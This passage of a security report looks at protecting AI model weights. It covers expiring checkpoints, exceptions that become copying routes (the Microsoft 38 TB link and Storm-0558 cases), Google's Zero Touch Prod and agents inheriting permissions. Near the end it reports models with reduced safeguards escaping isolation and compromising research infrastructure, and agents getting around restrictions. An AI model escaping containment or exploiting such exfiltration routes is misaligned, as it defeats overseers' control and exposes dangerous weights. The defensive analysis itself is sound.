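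Tinker's default settings would be a poor choice for this work. According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, the service keeps a checkpoint until the user deletes it, unless the user sets an expiry time. The owner of a training run can also publish a checkpoint for other users to load. For weakened models, a company should disable publishing and downloads and require an expiry time for everything the service saves. Tinker already accepts expiry times from one hour to ten years, so requiring one would be a small change. The service could usually delete a weakened model a few days after the team has checked its results.

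Researchers may want to keep the models in case someone questions the results, but they can instead keep the training data and settings and repeat the run if necessary. The data and settings also need protection because they amount to instructions for the attack. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their method for this reason. Any dangerous answers that the model gave during testing need protection too.

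While a weakened model exists, people can misuse it by asking it questions, without stealing anything. RAND advises against any separate interface that lets users of a highly capable model avoid the usual monitoring and limits. A safety team needs to ask the weakened model dangerous questions, so the service that runs the model can't block them. But the service can accept only questions from approved tests, record every answer, and shut down when the tests are finished.

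## How temporary exceptions become permanent copying routes

An exception is permission to bypass the normal interface for a stated need. A service that lets a safety team put dangerous questions to a weakened model is one exception, and debugging a live server by hand may require another. An exception that was sensible when the company granted it can still do harm if it stays open after the need has passed. It may become a bulk-copy path, a route by which a whole model, or a usable smaller version of it, can leave its protected store.

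No public record shows this happening to the weights of a frontier model. The argument relies on analogy with cases involving other kinds of data, mainly at Microsoft and Google.

### From an urgent fault to a forgotten copy

Suppose a company's best model starts giving garbled answers on one type of chip, and no signed tool can find the cause. Events might then go like this:

1. Customers complain, and managers want the fault fixed the same day.
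2. The security team lets one engineer read the weights for a week.
3. The engineer writes a script that copies the newest checkpoint to a debugging machine every night and compares its answers on two types of chip.
4. The script finds the fault. An evaluation team discovers the nightly copies and starts using them for its own tests.
5. The permission expires and the evaluation team's tests fail. Someone renews it for a year so that this won't happen again.
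6. The engineer changes jobs, but the script keeps running. At 2 TB a night, it saves 60 TB of complete models in a month.

Urgent faults are well documented, as Anthropic's three bugs and ByteDance's five lost days show. Companies also acknowledge exceptions. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it still had some to resolve, Google DeepMind's 2024 security levels allowed for them, and Google keeps a register of exceptions to its strictest rules for live systems.

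There is some evidence that routine work comes to depend on direct access. Google's engineers used to log in to machines with SSH, a standard tool for typing commands on a distant computer. Some teams came to rely on it to run fixed lists of commands or fetch data in a predictable format, which a much narrower tool could have done. A conference talk, *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, says engineers commonly "organically evolve operational processes" that require daily work on live systems, even at companies with strong security programs. This is a practitioner's impression, unsupported by measurements.

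The best evidence on renewal by default and forgotten data comes from two security failures at Microsoft.

### A link that opened 38 TB

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published some image recognition models through GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their page included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the link contained a signed token. The security company Wiz discovered that the link also gave access to other data, as it describes in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Whoever creates such a link chooses what it covers, what visitors may do there and when it expires.

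| Setting | What sharing the models required | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model files | The whole storage account, including 38 TB of private data |
| Permissions | Reading | Reading, overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | When the models were no longer on offer | October 6, 2051 |

The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The access also included permission to overwrite files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that took over the computers of people who followed the page's instructions.

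The link appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, and was originally due to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, someone extended it by 30 years. Neither company has explained why, but most likely the downloads stopped working and the person who fixed them didn't want to do it again. Wiz found the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

An administrator would have had trouble finding the token sooner. The user's browser creates this kind of token, and Azure keeps no record of it, so the storage account still looked private. An administrator can cancel a token only by changing the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Microsoft (2023) reported that its own scanner had found the link on GitHub, but that the company had wrongly dismissed it as a false alarm.

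Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed and that the feature had no flaw. It says users must create such links carefully, and it recommends lifetimes of an hour or less. Wiz blamed the lack of monitoring and advised against using this kind of link for outside sharing. Wiz has the stronger case, because without a list of links, security depends on every user choosing every setting correctly.

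Neither company reported finding a private model's weights among the files, but 38 TB is enough for 19 copies of a 2 TB model. The people who opened the account only wanted to share a few models that were already public.

### The stolen signing key

A signing key lets a company's computers confirm that a login is genuine. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, used a key stolen from Microsoft to forge logins. The group read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary.

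Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally attributed the theft of the key to a debugging copy. According to this account, the system that held the key crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory. A software error left the key in the dump. Engineers then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's ordinary network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft no longer had the logs to prove this but called it the most probable explanation.

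In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its account, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. It had earlier described moving dumps out of the isolated network as consistent with its standard process, but now said only that its rules had not prohibited this at the time, though they do today. Microsoft still thought it most likely that the key had left through some mistake and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment.

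The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 theories, including a quantum computer and a dishonest insider. The Board also criticized Microsoft for leaving the crash dump story uncorrected for six months, although the company had told the Board in November 2023 that the story was inaccurate.

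The case therefore illustrates a temporary measure that nobody ended, but it is poor evidence that debugging copies leak. Microsoft used to replace these signing keys by hand periodically. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this process, it paused the replacements. It meant to automate them, as it had already done for its business customers' logins, but had not done so by 2023, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was getting old. The stolen key, which dated from 2016 and was due to retire in March 2021, still worked more than two years later. The Board found that the key would not have been valid if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished the automation or set up a warning about old keys.

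RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour would delay the theft of a 2 TB model by centuries, but a signing key is small enough to get through at once. Microsoft could shut the hackers out by invalidating the key, but no company can invalidate a stolen model. Crash dumps can expose both keys and weights. A dump from a program that has just loaded a model may contain the weights, and engineers may not think of it as a copy of the model. Google turns off crash dumps on its most sensitive services, even though this makes debugging harder.

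### How Google removed direct access to live systems

Google has spent years replacing direct access with tools. Its program, Zero Touch Prod, requires every change to a live system to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency procedure that leaves a record. Google describes the goal as "removing direct human access to production roles". What engineers get instead depends on how predictable their work is:

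| Need | What Google provides |
|---|---|
| A few well-defined operations | A narrow tool that offers only those operations |
| Commands that nobody can list in advance | A proxy that checks and records each command, and asks a second person to approve risky ones |
| Low-level debugging that a proxy can't support | A direct login that a second person has approved, for a few teams |
| Getting back in after a lockout | A direct login without approval, using keys stored offline |

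The narrow tool is much like a mediated tool for weights, and Google prefers it wherever practical. The proxy is more flexible. An engineer sends it nearly the same command as before, and the proxy runs the command and returns the result.

Czapiński and Wolafka, who worked on reliability at Google, studied a sample of outage reports for *Zero Touch Prod* (2019). They found that about 13 percent of the outages the program was meant to address could have been prevented or made less serious, and that the savings were well above the cost of the change, though they published neither amount. Their findings are about outages rather than thefts. But because the same controls also prevent ordinary accidents, a security team can ask for money to stop something that happens every month.

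Their calculation for accidents is much like Nevo's for theft. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is under 1.4 percent for a team of 14, but more than 75 percent for the 1,400 people in 100 such teams.

Google's experience applies better to running models than to research on them. Google says that its requirement for reviewed code can slow new projects and experiments, and that some programs will always have to run without review. It runs these programs on separate machines from its sensitive services. This separation works for experiments on public data, but an interpretability researcher may need to run an experimental program on their company's most sensitive data.

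### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to make every permission expire. Google's temporary grants typically last less than a day. If an engineer needs to read the weights for two hours each month, twelve eight-hour grants would provide 96 hours of access a year, about 1 percent of the 8,760 hours that permanent access would allow. Someone who breaks into the engineer's account on a random day will probably find no access to use.

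However, expiry does little to limit what a thief can copy while a permission is active. At 10 gigabits per second, even the one hour that Microsoft recommends for its links is long enough to copy 4.5 TB, so the egress limit has to stay in force during the exception. Expiry also annoys people whose work depends on the permission, and they may respond by renewing it for much longer, as happened in the 38 TB case. A company should require a new reason for each renewal and should not let a renewal last longer than the original period.

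Two-person approval takes a colleague's time and can delay an urgent repair at night. For very sensitive services, Google also requires the request to cite an ongoing emergency. If two people each have an independent 2 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 0.04 percent. But honest approvers can miss things. A colleague asked to approve the Microsoft link would have seen a request to share public models, and whoever approved the customer's copy of Miqu might have thought it equally harmless. The request should therefore show how much data the permission would open and for how long. An approver who saw 38 TB listed on a request to share a few models might well have refused it.

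Emergency access is harder to design because the approval system may be broken. In Czapiński and Wolafka's scheme, an engineer can act alone in an emergency after giving a reason, but this should alert the security team. If the proxy fails, engineers can ask for temporary membership in the groups with direct access. For lockouts, Google keeps the login keys on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything an engineer types. Staff may use the emergency route when there is no emergency because it is quicker, so Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often this happens.

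RAND's fifth level is much stricter and would prohibit connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. A company would have to keep every debugging tool and spare part inside and accept that some faults will take days longer to fix. The delays would be expensive at the earlier estimate of $32,000 an hour for an idle cluster of 16,000 chips, but that may be reasonable for a model whose theft would be a national security disaster. The rule also has the advantage of leaving no emergency permission to renew, as does the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves.

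For less extreme cases, the most useful remedy is probably to treat a repeated exception as a request for a new tool. Google audits its temporary grants so that it can improve its tools and make the next grant unnecessary. Suppose each exception takes two hours of staff time for the request, the approval and the audit, while a tool takes 80 hours to write and eight to review. After 44 uses, the tool has saved as much time as it took. That is ten months for a weekly task but 22 years for one that comes up twice a year, so a company will always have some rare exceptions left.

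Google says the tools also bring maintenance work, mistakes in the access rules, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. A proxy can also halt work when it fails, and it gives attackers a central target. Google runs several copies of each proxy to reduce the risk of a halt, and passes on the requester's identity so that the proxy needs no special permissions of its own.

Finally, a company should keep a central list of approved copies, with a location, an owner and a deletion date for each, and regularly scan its storage to compare what is there with the list. A scan for large files will easily find full checkpoints, because few other files are so large, but it would miss a 102 MB adapter from a weakened model. Staff also have to follow up the results, which Microsoft failed to do with its link. The company needs a list of permissions and links too, because in the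 38 TB case the data was stored where it belonged but could be reached through a forgotten link.

### AI agents as users of weight-access tools

AI agents now do much of the work that gives rise to exceptions. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

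| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

The success of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. Mediated tools could support monitoring, since an agent can do most of that job with a fixed stream of measurements and never needs the weights. But the tools are largely serving code, so building them requires the kind of programming the agents did worst at.

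Agents could still reduce the time it takes to replace exceptions. In the example above, suppose an agent reduces the engineer's share of the writing from 80 hours to eight. With eight hours of review, the tool saves as much time as it took to build after eight uses instead of 44. If the agent succeeds only a quarter of the time, and an engineer has to start from scratch whenever it fails, the average break-even point is 38 uses. That estimate is too pessimistic, since a failed attempt usually leaves some usable code and success rates are rising fast. Review will then become the main demand on engineers' time, taking up half of the total when an agent writes the tool, compared with 9 percent when a person does.

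The reason to worry about agents is that they multiply the holders of access. Valente and Zalewski (2026) warn in *Beyond Zero*, a description of Google's new access system, that an agent may receive all of its user's permissions, which are often more than the job requires. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Valente as saying that "millions of agents" had joined Google's hundreds of thousands of workers. One person can run many agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

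If 50 engineers with raw access each run 20 agents that inherit it, the number of holders rises from 50 to 1,050. At Czapiński and Wolafka's rate of 0.1 percent per holder, the chance of at least one serious mistake rises from 5 to 65 percent. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, because a malicious instruction hidden in a document might fool all of them or none.

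Agents may also get around a restriction that blocks their task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during security tests in 2026, models with reduced safeguards escaped their intended isolation and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

Google proposes having an AI system judge each action separately. The decision would depend on what the user is working on, what the agent is trying to do and how sensitive the data is, and a bulk export could require a manager's approval. Critics quoted by InfoQ object that Google has not finished building the system and that AI is too unpredictable to control access. Valente and Zalewski keep fixed rules as a minimum and add the AI's judgment on top. For weights, the fixed rules should be the main protection, because a cap on outgoing data holds even if the AI misjudges what an agent intends.

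Whether agents help or hurt depends mostly on whose permissions they use. Google's *AI in SRE* describes an approach for live systems in which people approve an agent's actions at first, then give it more freedom in stages. A company could likewise give each agent its own identity with access only to signed tools, even when the agent's user has an exception. This rule would be less disruptive for agents than for people, because an engineer who waits four hours for a review loses half a working day, while a company can pause an agent with almost no loss.

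Agents should not be able to approve each other's requests for exceptions. If the same model writes a request and reviews it, a single flaw or hidden instruction could cause both the request and its approval, so the review would add very little protection.
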